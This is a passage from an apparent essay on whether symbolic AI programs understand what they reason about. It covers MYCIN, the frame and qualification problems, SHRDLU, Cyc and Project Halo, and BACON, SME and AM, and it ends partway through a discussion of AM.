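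*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book, describes how McCarthy mischievously told the program that a male patient's sample came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb. MYCIN accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nothing in it connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy.

### A rule without its reason

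William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that this led to the question, "How could Mycin understand the rule?"

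In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) sets out the reasoning behind the rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, which is undesirable, so the doctor should not give it. MYCIN's rule went straight from the child's age to the advice and contained none of the steps in between. When the program asked for a piece of information, a doctor could type "WHY", but MYCIN would only display the rule that needed it. It could not explain why the rule was right. Clancey discovered how much was missing when he tried to use the same rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. The knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

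In ordinary cases, a rule gives the same advice whether or not its user knows the reason for it, but Clancey points out that someone who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule. If a child has an infection that might be fatal and tetracycline is the drug that would cure it, curing the infection matters more than preventing black teeth. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, caused by a fungus that people normally catch in the San Joaquin Valley. The patients had not been to the valley, but newspapers reported that unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A doctor who knows how the fungus reaches the body can make sense of this, because it infected the patients in the usual way once the wind had brought it to them. A program that links the disease only to travel cannot reach that explanation.

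Tests could therefore detect the effect of the missing reasons, which counts against MYCIN even on the ability account of understanding. But adding them might not settle Clancey's question. Each link in the chain has its own explanation, and Clancey notes that these explanations soon reach the chemistry of bonding. They would all be more rules if they were written into MYCIN. Clancey had once labelled a printout of the program's rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought a better label was "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

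### The closed-world assumption

A program needs some rule for statements it has no record of, and a very common rule is to count them as false. The logician Raymond Reiter named this the *closed-world assumption*, and his *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) illustrates it with an airline's records. Airlines do not list all the flights they don't operate, so a clerk who finds no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that there is none.

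In pure logic, a statement is not false just because it cannot be proved. Reiter imagines a database with four teachers and three students, in which teacher a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, most people would answer c and d. A resolution program given only these facts cannot prove that anyone fails to teach B, because they don't include a statement that the list is complete. The list covers four of the 12 possible pairs of teacher and student, so someone would have to add the other eight as negative facts by hand. Under the closed-world assumption, the program supplies them itself by accepting the negation of any basic statement it cannot prove.

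Reiter acknowledges that the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If d also teaches B but the school has not recorded it, the program concludes that d does not teach B. This false conclusion looks the same as a true one, and because the method can produce it, the method is not sound. A new fact can also overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction. Logicians call such reasoning *nonmonotonic*.

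The closed-world assumption, which treats any statement a program cannot prove as false, can produce a contradiction. Suppose a database contains only the statement that an infection is bacterial or viral. The program cannot prove that the infection is bacterial, so it concludes that it is not. For the same reason, it concludes that the infection is not viral. Together, these conclusions contradict the statement in the database. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database if every clause has at most one alternative without a "not" in front of it, and many practical databases have that form. Even then, the program can wrongly conclude that something is false because the database omits it.

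MYCIN did not follow Reiter's rule, since it could leave a question open. But a doctor who reads "tetracycline" and infers that the patient needs nothing else assumes MYCIN's list of treatments is complete. Reiter also offers a good explanation of why MYCIN accepted the amniotic fluid sample. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter (1978) observes that a program can answer questions without stored negative facts, but needs them to reject impossible information. To refuse the sample, MYCIN would have needed the fact that male patients have no amniotic fluid, and nobody writing rules about infections had a reason to include it.

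### The frame problem

A program can also lose facts when something changes. Suppose a red block A stands on a blue block B in situation s0. A program might contain `On(A, B, s0)` and `Colour(A, red, s0)`, together with an axiom that after anyone moves x to y, x is on y. If someone then moves A to the table, creating situation s1, the program can derive `On(A, table, s1)`. It cannot derive that A is still red, because its only statement about A's colour concerns s0.

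To close the gap, a person can add an axiom that a block keeps its colour when anyone moves a block. Such statements are called *frame axioms*, and the difficulty of stating or avoiding them all is the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Even a tiny world needs many of them. A world with four properties (the position, colour and size of each block, and whether a lamp is on) and three actions (moving a block, painting one, and switching the lamp) has 12 pairs of an action and a property. Moving changes position, painting changes colour, and the switch changes the lamp. The other nine pairs each need a frame axiom. Two more are needed because moving one block leaves the other blocks in place, and painting one leaves the colours of the others unchanged. So there are 11 axioms about what stays the same and only three about what changes. With 100 actions and 1,000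 properties, if each action changes a single property, there are 99,900 pairs in which the action leaves the property unchanged. Reiter adds that blocks also stay where they are when it thunders or when someone speaks.

In 1972, Erik Sandewall proposed letting a program assume that an action leaves every property unchanged unless it can derive that the property changed. This one default replaces all 11 axioms. As Reiter remarks, it reverses the closed-world assumption, because the program accepts a positive fact after failing to prove its negation.

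### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a short story for which this default gives the wrong answer. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man usually called Fred. Under the axioms, Fred is alive at the start, the gun is loaded after the loading, and firing the loaded gun kills him. Everything else stays the same unless the program can derive a change.

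Any reader concludes that the gun stays loaded during the wait and that Fred dies. But the program may apply its default in a different order:

1. Fred is alive at the start, and he stays alive during the loading and the wait.
2. Nothing derived so far shows that the shot kills him, so he is alive after the shot as well.
3. A loaded gun would have killed him, so the gun was not loaded when it went off.
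4. The gun was loaded before the wait, so it became unloaded during the wait.

Each step obeys the rules. The two stories each contain one departure from the default, Fred's death in one and the gun's unloading in the other. McCarthy's method of *circumscription*, which allows only as many exceptions as the facts require, therefore gives no basis for preferring either story. It yields only the conclusion that one of the two things happened.

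People reject the second story because they know that guns do not unload themselves while somebody waits. Hanks and McDermott could have written that fact down, but the default was meant to spare people from writing down such things. Yoav Shoham suggested that programs should prefer the story in which changes happen as late as possible, which correctly predicts that Fred dies. Henry Kautz gave a counterexample in which a man parks his car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. Shoham's rule implies that the car was stolen at the last possible moment, although it could have been stolen at any time that day.

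Later methods handle both examples. In 1991 Reiter published a solution with one axiom for each property. A block is red after an action if and only if either the action painted it red, or it was already red and the action did not paint it another colour. The program can use ordinary deduction with these axioms. However, the axiom for colour makes painting the only thing that can change a block's colour, so if the block fades in the sun, the program will still prove that it is red. Reiter solved the problem of writing the axioms compactly, but his solution covers only the causes of change that somebody has listed.

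### The qualification problem

An axiom about what an action does also needs conditions. If a robot arm grips a block and rises, the block rises with it, unless the block is glued down, too heavy, covered in oil, or held by someone. The list of such exceptions has no natural end, a difficulty McCarthy named the *qualification problem*.

Writing out the exceptions to a rule that come to mind can leave a program unable to apply the rule, as Reiter shows with the example of birds. If the axiom says that birds fly unless they are penguins, ostriches and so on, the program has to prove that Tweety is none of these before it can conclude that Tweety flies. Usually its only information is that Tweety is a bird.

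A default works better here too. The program assumes that Tweety is an ordinary bird until it can derive otherwise. McCarthy argues in *Common Sense Reasoning*, another part of his 1984 lecture, that people rely on a similar convention. A judge will side with a customer who orders a bird cage and gets one without a top. But if the builder includes a top and the customer refuses to pay in full because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, since the customer should have mentioned the penguin. Circumscription also lets people add exceptions later without rewriting the old axioms.

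That is an advance, but somebody still has to notice each exception and enter it. For example, MYCIN's rule about tetracycline could have included the clause "unless the infection is likely to be fatal and no other drug will work". A doctor who knows that the rule protects children's teeth does not need that clause or any later one, because the exceptions follow from the reason for the rule.

### SHRDLU

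All these difficulties shrink if the programmer also creates the world the program deals with. Terry Winograd did this with SHRDLU, which he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970. The program controlled a simulated robot arm above a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. Users could type an English instruction to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, and SHRDLU worked out what "it" referred to. It kept a record of its actions and could explain each one by naming the goal it served. When a user defined a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU built one. No earlier program had used language so flexibly, and many people took it as a sign that machines would soon understand English.

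As Reiter notes, SHRDLU relied on the closed-world assumption, treating anything it could not derive from its data as false. Flights exist whether or not an airline records them, but SHRDLU's table existed only in the program's data, so the assumption was true because the data could not leave out a block. The frame problem was also easy to handle. When the arm moved a block, the program changed that block's entry and left the rest alone. It did not have to account for other changes, such as a block fading in the sun or sticking to the table, because Winograd had not programmed any.

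SHRDLU runs into difficulty when a word depends on knowledge from outside its world of blocks. A user could tell it that she owned certain blocks, and it would work out which things in the box were hers. The philosopher John Haugeland later imagined offering it a squirt gun in exchange for a block. SHRDLU had no entry for "trade", and adding a definition would hardly help, because judging the offer requires knowing what people want things for and what it means for a thing to stop being yours. SHRDLU recorded ownership only as a label linking a person to a block, and it had no way to represent buying, lending or stealing.

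Researchers hoped to get from such miniature worlds to the real one by enlarging and joining them. This did not work, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it could not. Winograd had written the meaning of each word as a small program about blocks, so a new subject required new programs that had to work with all the old ones. Even within the blocks world, the system was less competent than it looked. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled working through the published dialogue line by line and said that the system might well have failed on a question unlike those in it.

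### Do human experts differ?

Human experts have limits too. A heart surgeon who knows little about cholera can still understand hearts. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, similarly suggest asking how well a program does on a specific set of tasks instead of arguing about who or what deserves to be called an expert.

The evidence from MYCIN supports this reply. Five of the nine human prescribers in the 1979 study missed a treatable pathogen at least once, so people also fail without warning. Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. If a missing justification showed that MYCIN did not understand its rules, it would show the same about many doctors. The argument about the two patients also applies to people, because a specialist who sees only a written summary cannot distinguish between two patients with the same summary.

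But a specialist can ask a question that is not on the form. If she reads that the patient has cholera, she might ask how much fluid the patient has lost, or say that this is not her field and call someone else. Buchanan thought it was an important gap that expert systems contained little information about their own limits. He recalled that Socrates considered it a mark of wisdom to know when not to claim expertise.

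Recognising such cases matters a great deal for safety. McCarthy says that MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limitations, so the doctor had to recognise these cases. As a test of whether a doctor or a program understands medicine, however, this ability is both too easy and too strict. It is too easy because a vending machine can reject foreign coins without understanding money, and MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was not much better evidence of understanding. It is too strict because a brilliant surgeon who overestimates her knowledge of cholera still understands surgery.

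How a person handles a case after noticing that it is unusual is better evidence of understanding. The doctor who gives a dying child tetracycline, or who works out that the wind carried a fungus over the hills, uses knowledge from outside the rule to decide what to do about it. On the ability account, this is a large part of understanding medicine, and MYCIN lacked it. The account does not limit this ability to humans. Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a program called NEOMYCIN, in which he made some of the missing structure explicit, such as how diseases fall into families and which questions to ask first. A program could have explained the Bay Area outbreak if someone had given it a model of how wind carries fungal spores.

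## Can the boundary be removed by writing down more knowledge?

MYCIN gave dangerous advice about cholera because it contained no information about dehydration or death. The obvious remedy is to add that information, and to keep adding general knowledge until the program has as much as its users. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent almost forty years trying to do this.

### The knowledge hypothesis

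Lenat set out his reasoning with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They compared an expert system's competence to a plateau that ends in a cliff. People's competence also drops outside their expertise, but less steeply, because they have more general knowledge to fall back on. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then an analogy with water pipes (checking for leaks), and finally hitting the machine. A program that diagnoses skin diseases lacks such knowledge, and might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum's *Breadth Hypothesis* was that handling unexpected situations often requires very general knowledge or an analogy with a distant subject. John McCarthy commented on a draft in a 1987 letter, now in the SAILDART archive, and pointed out that his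 own paper on MYCIN and cholera dealt with the same idea.

They also estimated how much knowledge a program would need. They thought that people know about a million *frames*' worth, where a frame is a program's record of one concept. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. Another assumed that a person stores four new items an hour for the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, which gives 800,000. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that people could enter the knowledge by hand in about a decade, using 200 person-years of work and $50 million. After that, they thought, the program could learn faster by reading, and later by doing its own research. Learning could not come first, in their view, because a learner has to relate new things to what it already knows.

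These numbers made the plan testable, but its proponents also claimed that intelligence needs no undiscovered reasoning mechanism, since methods of reasoning are themselves knowledge. That claim made the plan harder to refute, because if a program with a million frames still failed, a defender could always reply that it lacked knowledge of how to use them.

### Dreyfus and Smith

Hubert Dreyfus thought that writing down more knowledge would never remove the boundary. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) first developed his argument at length, starting from the need for someone to apply a rule to a situation. For example, someone has to decide whether the rule "Speak quietly in a library" covers the library's café, or a person shouting that the building is on fire. We can add an exception for emergencies, but then we need to decide whether a lost child is an emergency. If applying a rule always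 required another rule, nobody could ever act. People do act, so Dreyfus concluded that the regress must end in something other than rules. He thought it ends in skills and shared practices, such as a feeling for how loud is too loud, which people acquire by growing up among others.

A computer does not get stuck in this regress. When a resolution program finds two matching clauses, it combines them without looking up a rule for combining clauses. But this only shows that the program can stop looking up rules, and it may stop in the wrong place, as MYCIN did with cholera. Dreyfus's argument is more useful as a prediction. If people handle exceptions by skill rather than by consulting a list, new exceptions should keep turning up however long the programmers' list becomes. Lenat and Feigenbaum's hypothesis implies that new exceptions should become rarer and easier to deal with.

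The two sides also disagreed about whether a description of a skill can replace the skill. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that their principle might not apply to perception and movement. They proposed describing these activities in enough detail for the program to understand people doing them. One of their test cases was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." They thought a reader needs knowledge about the world to work out that "it" means the dog. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus replied that readers can imagine how they would feel in Mary's place, without consulting facts about dogs, windows and typical human reactions.

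Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a different criticism in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. He objected that they had jumped from broad intuitions about intelligence to detailed engineering proposals, with almost no theory of representation and meaning in between. He used twelve questions to compare formal logic, Lenat and Feigenbaum's position, and his own, which he called embedded computation. Smith argued that a representation's meaning depends on its situation and use, so an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents. He also wanted the system's symbols to have meaning for the system itself. An encyclopedia's entries have meaning for its readers, and adding more entries would not give them meaning for the encyclopedia.

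For example, a program can store the sentence "The meeting starts in ten minutes" along with a thousand facts about meetings and still be unable to calculate how much time is left, because that depends on when someone said the sentence and what time it is now. A clock would help, but it is a connection to the world, not another sentence in the database. Lenat rejected as mysticism the stronger claim that an intelligent system must have a body.

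### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat began building the knowledge base in 1984 and called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia". His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, but mostly wrote down what the articles left out. Someone who writes that a process uses coke to turn ore into metal, for example, assumes readers know that the metal is worth more than the coke or the ore. The team recorded that fact and then generalised it to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs.

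Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives other examples: nobody eats while asleep; a person's nose is normally visible, but the heart is not; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Such statements have exceptions, so Cyc treats most of them as true by default and places each one in a *context*, a group of statements that share assumptions. The statement about noses belongs to a context that assumes healthy people and enough light. A different context, which assumes total darkness, can contain the statement that you cannot see anything, and the two statements do not contradict each other.

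People enter these statements in CycL, a language based on formal logic. Here is a rule about Canada:

```
(#$implies
  (#$isa ?X #$CanadianProvince)
  (#$geopoliticalSubdivision #$Canada ?X))
```

The mark `#$` introduces a fixed name, and `?X` is a variable. The rule means that every Canadian province is a political subdivision of Canada. If Cyc is also given the statement that Manitoba is a Canadian province, it substitutes Manitoba for `?X` and derives that Manitoba is a political subdivision of Canada. As in the family example, Cyc would take the same step if someone replaced every name with a meaningless label.

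Choosing the form of a statement could take philosophical work, and Lenat hired many philosophers. A programmer might record that John gave Mary a book as `Give(John, Mary, Book1)`, but that leaves no place to add that it happened in August or that John was happy about it. Cyc instead names the event and attaches separate statements about the giver, the receiver and the book, so anyone can add more later. This solution comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson.

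By 1995 the team had entered about a million statements about 100,000 concepts, in about a hundred person-years of work. Lenat wrote that Cyc was nearing the point where it could begin to learn by reading. According to Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 essay written as an obituary, the project eventually took 2,000 person-years and $200 million and produced 30 million rules. That is ten times the labour and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had forecast. Cyc still did not learn by reading on its own. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that people still checked each axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base.

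Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a kind of heart surgery), and the program was meant to show why it selected each patient. Lenat said in a 2019 talk that the clinic's system needed about 120,000 new assertions, but 95% of the assertions it used to answer queries were already in Cyc. This is the best evidence that broad knowledge can be reused, though it comes from the company that sold the system.

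In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limits. Several organisations had tested it but had not published the results. It was not even clear how much of the knowledge base dealt with common sense and how much with specialist subjects such as medical records.

Recent judgements of Cyc are mostly negative, but not all reject its aim. Liu calls the project a failure and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside the company as "lukewarm", possibly because the system was closed. But Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the goal of a comprehensive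 knowledge resource persists. The paper's 32 authors include people who had worked on Cyc.

### Project Halo

Project Halo was the nearest thing to a published outside test of Cyc. In 2002 Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to formalise 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The teams came from Cycorp, which Lenat had founded to develop Cyc; SRI International, a Californian research institute; and Ontoprise, a German software company. They then had to answer new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American secondary-school students take for university credit.

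They had four months to write the knowledge and two weeks to translate the 100 exam questions into their formal languages by hand. A committee checked that the translations neither added nor left out information. Three chemistry professors then graded the answers and the explanations.

| Team | Starting point | Who wrote the chemistry | Multiple-choice answers correct | First running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
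| SRI | A library of general concepts | Programmers with four chemists | About 70% | 5 hours |
| Ontoprise | Nothing | Programmers | About 70% | 2 hours |
| Cycorp | Thousands of concepts from Cyc | Programmers | Just over 50% | Over 12 hours |

On the whole exam, most of the graders gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness. This corresponded to about 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, close to the average student's 2.82. Each team's work cost about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages.

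Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others, but the extra knowledge brought no measurable advantage. Cycorp did slightly better than the others on the detailed questions, but SRI clearly won the section that included some common-sense reasoning. This is only weak evidence against the Breadth Hypothesis, because chemistry exams need little everyday knowledge, SRI had chemists to help it, and Cycorp lost multiple-choice marks when its program gave more than one letter. Cycorp's explanations were also too detailed, and some ran to more than 16 pages.

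Some failures did not come from missing facts about chemicals. One problem was to find the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and judge whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut takes the concentration of hydrogen ions to be √(K × C), where K measures the strength of the acid and C is its concentration. With K = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and C = 10⁻⁵, this gives about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or a pH of 7.4. But a pH above 7 is alkaline, and adding an acid to pure water cannot make it alkaline. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that come from the water, which outnumber those from the phenol. Including them gives a pH just below 7.

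All three systems failed badly on this question, which requires a program to detect that its own method has produced an absurd result and explain why. They also failed to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and the 3 in 3HNO₃. They contained the relevant facts but had no method for comparing them.

The systems lost other marks because programmers had recorded something incorrectly, overlooked an assumption, or used the wrong level of detail. The textbook alone was a poor guide because it was written for readers who could fill the gaps. SRI's chemists helped by condensing the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of laws and terms before the programmers started.

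### Cracking an egg

Everyday knowledge can be harder to write down than chemistry. *The Egg Cracking Problem* (Chavez, 2001) reproduces a test case proposed by Davis. A cook knocks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the halves of the shell apart. The contents fall into the bowl with the yolk unbroken, and the cook still holds the shell. The task is to write axioms from which a program can derive this outcome.

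A rough attempt needs at least eight general statements:

1. A raw egg is a brittle shell with liquid inside.
2. A brittle shell cracks without shattering if it hits a hard edge with moderate force.
3. The rim of a glass bowl is a hard edge.
4. Pulling apart the halves of a cracked shell leaves an opening.
5. Liquid falls out of an opening underneath it.
6. A falling liquid lands in an open container directly below, if there is room.
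7. A yolk stays whole if it falls only a short distance.
8. People keep hold of what they are holding until they let go.

The program must also be told that the cook used moderate force, that the bowl is the right way up and under the egg, and that it is big enough. It can then derive the crack from statements 1 to 3, the opening from 4, the fall from 5, the landing from 6, the whole yolk from 7, and the shell in the cook's hands from 8. "Moderate" and "short" still need definitions, and the program needs some solution to the frame problem so that it can infer that the bowl is still there after each step.

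Davis also asked what happens if someone changes the story. Most people can answer at once, but the eight statements are not enough:

| Change to the story | What the eight statements give | Knowledge to add |
|---|---|---|
| The egg is hard-boiled | No outcome, because statement 1 covers only raw eggs | Boiling makes the inside solid, and a solid does not pour |
| The bowl is made of paper | No crack, because the rim is not a hard edge | Paper bends when an egg hits it |
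| The bowl is upside down | No landing place for the egg | Liquid runs down a curved surface and spreads over the table |
| The cook puts the egg in the bowl and presses down | No outcome | Steady pressure can crush a shell and mix its pieces with the egg |

Published solutions are far more careful. Morgenstern's 52-page paper *Mid-sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (2001) presents one and describes it as larger than the Yale shooting problem but much smaller than Cyc. Shanahan's *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* presents another, using a logic for reasoning about events. *Problem Page*, Miller and Morgenstern's collection of such challenges, calls formalising the knowledge for even simple problems "a huge undertaking".

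### Too little knowledge, or the wrong kind?

The egg problem fits both views. Someone can handle every change in the table by writing a few more sentences. A supporter of Lenat can add that the sentence about liquids on curved surfaces will also help with rain on umbrellas. A supporter of Dreyfus can reply that a cook never needed a list of such sentences, and that someone will always think of another change. To decide between them, researchers would have to write a theory, collect changes to the story from people who had not seen the theory, and measure how much work each change took to handle, repeating this as the theory grew. The results would favour Lenat if the work per change fell over time, and Dreyfus if it stayed steady.

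Cyc's builders could have made that measurement on an enormous scale, but they never published one. Cyc's failure to learn by reading refutes the schedule that Lenat and Feigenbaum gave in 1987 and makes their idea of a critical mass of knowledge less likely to be right, but it does not prove that a system with 300 million statements would fail too. The phenol question does not settle the matter either, because a programmer could write rules for checking the results of a shortcut. Lenat and Feigenbaum would count such rules as knowledge. But if every remedy counts as knowledge, no failure can be evidence that a system lacked something else.

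Language models provide better evidence against one part of the plan. In 1995 Lenat considered the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and wrote that statistics and word frequencies could not determine who "they" were. He concluded that people had to write down common sense by hand before machines could learn much from text. Language models now routinely resolve such pronouns after learning from text without a hand-written knowledge base, so writing down common sense did not have to come first.

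This shows that a program can acquire much of the competence Lenat wanted without anyone stating the rules. Dreyfus may still have been wrong about what was missing, since a model trained on text has not grown up in a human body or learned to crack an egg with its hands. Lenat and Marcus still saw a use for explicit knowledge. They proposed combining language models, whose answers are plausible but sometimes wrong, with a system like Cyc, which can show every step of an argument and the source of each premise.

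## Who turns a problem into symbols, and is that where the understanding lies?

In every example so far, from Ada's family to the Project Halo exam, people turned most or all of the problem into symbols before a program reasoned about it. If this translation requires most of the understanding, a correct derivation may be better evidence of the translators' understanding than of the program's.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

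Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this argument against AI programs built to model scientific discovery and analogy. (Hofstadter also invented the p-q system.) They used the term *high-level perception* for making sense of complex data at an abstract level, and argued that researchers had skipped it by giving their programs descriptions written by hand.

One of their targets was BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s to find numerical laws in tables of data. Its best-known result is Kepler's third law, under which the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. The first version received only the distances (D) and periods (P) in this table, and worked out the other columns itself:

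| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

BACON divides one column by another if they rise together, and multiplies them if one rises while the other falls. D and P rise together, so BACON tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies D by D/P and gets D²/P. This rises while D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P². The result is the same in every row, so BACON reports it as a law.

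The same numbers describe three cubes with edges of length 1, 2 and 3, if D is the area of one face and P is the volume. BACON's result then means that the area cubed equals the volume squared. BACON would take the same steps whether the numbers came from planets or cubes.

Chalmers and colleagues objected that Kepler never had such a table. He had many kinds of data and could interpret them in many ways. For years he tried to explain the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits. Whoever drew up a table with only these two columns had already ruled out nearly all of the wrong approaches. BACON's developers also admitted, in a passage Heeffer quotes in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, that the numbers "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly".

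A later version, BACON.3, used realistic figures for the six planets that Kepler knew. It was given each planet's distance from the Sun and the number of degrees the planet moves around the Sun in a day. The distance cubed times the daily motion squared is about 0.97 for both Mercury (0.387³ × 4.091²) and the Earth (1³ × 0.986²). The realistic figures deal with the complaint about invented numbers, but people had still chosen which quantities to give the program.

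Heeffer's other example shows how much depends on that choice. When light enters water, the sine of its angle before the surface divided by the sine of its angle after it is always the same. BACON.4 found this law after its developers told it to look at sines. BACON.5 received the lengths of the sides of triangles instead, but the ratio of those lengths is the sine. For many centuries the main authority on refraction was a table by the astronomer Ptolemy, who listed the angles in water for light arriving at 10°, 20° and so on up to 80°:

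8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5, 50

The gaps between these numbers shrink by exactly half a degree each time, so the formula r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the angle in air and r the angle in water, fits all eight perfectly. The sine law gives about 47.6° for the last one. Heeffer concludes that a program working from the historical data would have found the wrong law. He attributes the pattern to an old practice, common in Babylonian astronomy, of constructing tables with steadily shrinking increments. A historian who knows about that practice has a reason to distrust the table that can't be found in the eight numbers themselves.

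BACON's developers claimed that their method covered only part of science. According to Heeffer, they guessed that scientists spend between 1 and 10 percent of their time finding laws in data. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people received data equivalent to Kepler's without being told what the numbers measured. Four found his third law and a fifth came very close, using search methods similar to BACON's. This is good evidence that BACON resembles people who already have the right table of data. It also helps the critics, because the four found the law without knowing that the numbers described planets.

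### The Structure-Mapping Engine and its defenders

Chalmers and colleagues made the same complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies. In the theory behind it, as *The Structure-Mapping Engine* explains, an analogy carries knowledge from one subject, the base, into another, the target. Here is a small example of the kind of input it takes:

- Base: `Attracts(sun, planet)`, `Heavier(sun, planet)`, `Orbits(planet, sun)`, and a statement that the first and second facts cause the third.
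- Target: `Attracts(nucleus, electron)`, `Heavier(nucleus, electron)`.

SME pairs statements that have the same relation, so the sun goes with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It discards any pairing that would match one object with two others, and it ranks pairings higher if they preserve large systems of connected relations. It then copies over what the description of the atom lacks, which gives `Orbits(electron, nucleus)` as a guess about atoms.

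The guess depends on the word `Attracts` appearing in both lists. A physicist could just as well have written `GravityPulls` for the sun and `ChargePulls` for the nucleus, and SME's basic rule would not have matched them because it matches only identical relations. Whoever wrote `Attracts` twice had already noticed that the two forces are alike, which is a large part of seeing the analogy.

SME's developers replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) that SME's inputs usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so it has to select the best interpretation from many. They also denied ever claiming that SME discovered the analogy between the atom and the solar system. In their view, discovering it would also require thinking of the solar system in the first place.

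Their best evidence was PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that used SME to extend its own theories of physics. In one run, PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick is put into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its past examples for similar behaviour and found a case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal. SME matched pressure with temperature, and PHINEAS proposed a new process, PROCESS-1, that equalises temperatures as liquid flow equalises pressures. The proposal did not specify what the heat flows through. PHINEAS had stored the facts that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid touches it, so it could fill the gap and then test whether the new theory explained the temperature changes.

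PHINEAS is a counterexample to the strongest form of the criticism, that a program with a separate matching module can never build its own representations. It is weaker evidence about the first step, because people supplied the description of the brick and the background physics.

Forbus and colleagues also examined the critics' alternative, Copycat, a program Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell. It solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" One good answer is aabbdd, which requires noticing the pairs of letters. Copycat groups the letters while it looks for the analogy, and may regroup them if it gets stuck. But people had decided in advance which concepts it could treat as similar, such as "successor" and "predecessor", and had set numbers for how readily each would change. Forbus and colleagues called this the same hand-tailoring that the critics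 condemned. They also argued that perception and analogy can be studied separately even though they affect each other, just as biologists learn a great deal by studying breathing and circulation separately, though these too depend heavily on each other.

This reply shows that the critics had not solved the problem, but it does not show that SME had. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) later listed hand-coded representations as a limitation of most analogy research, including some of their own.

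### AM and the notation that did half the work

Before Cyc, Lenat had built a program that seemed to invent its own concepts. AM (1976) started with elementary ideas about sets and lists and about 240 rules of thumb for modifying them and judging which results were interesting. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and then at a famous conjecture about primes. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs how it did this. Lenat had given AM a definition of when two lists are equal, which in ordinary words is roughly:

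```
Equal(x, y):
  x and y are both empty, or
  neither is empty, and
    their first items are the same, and
    Equal(the rest of x, the rest of y)
```

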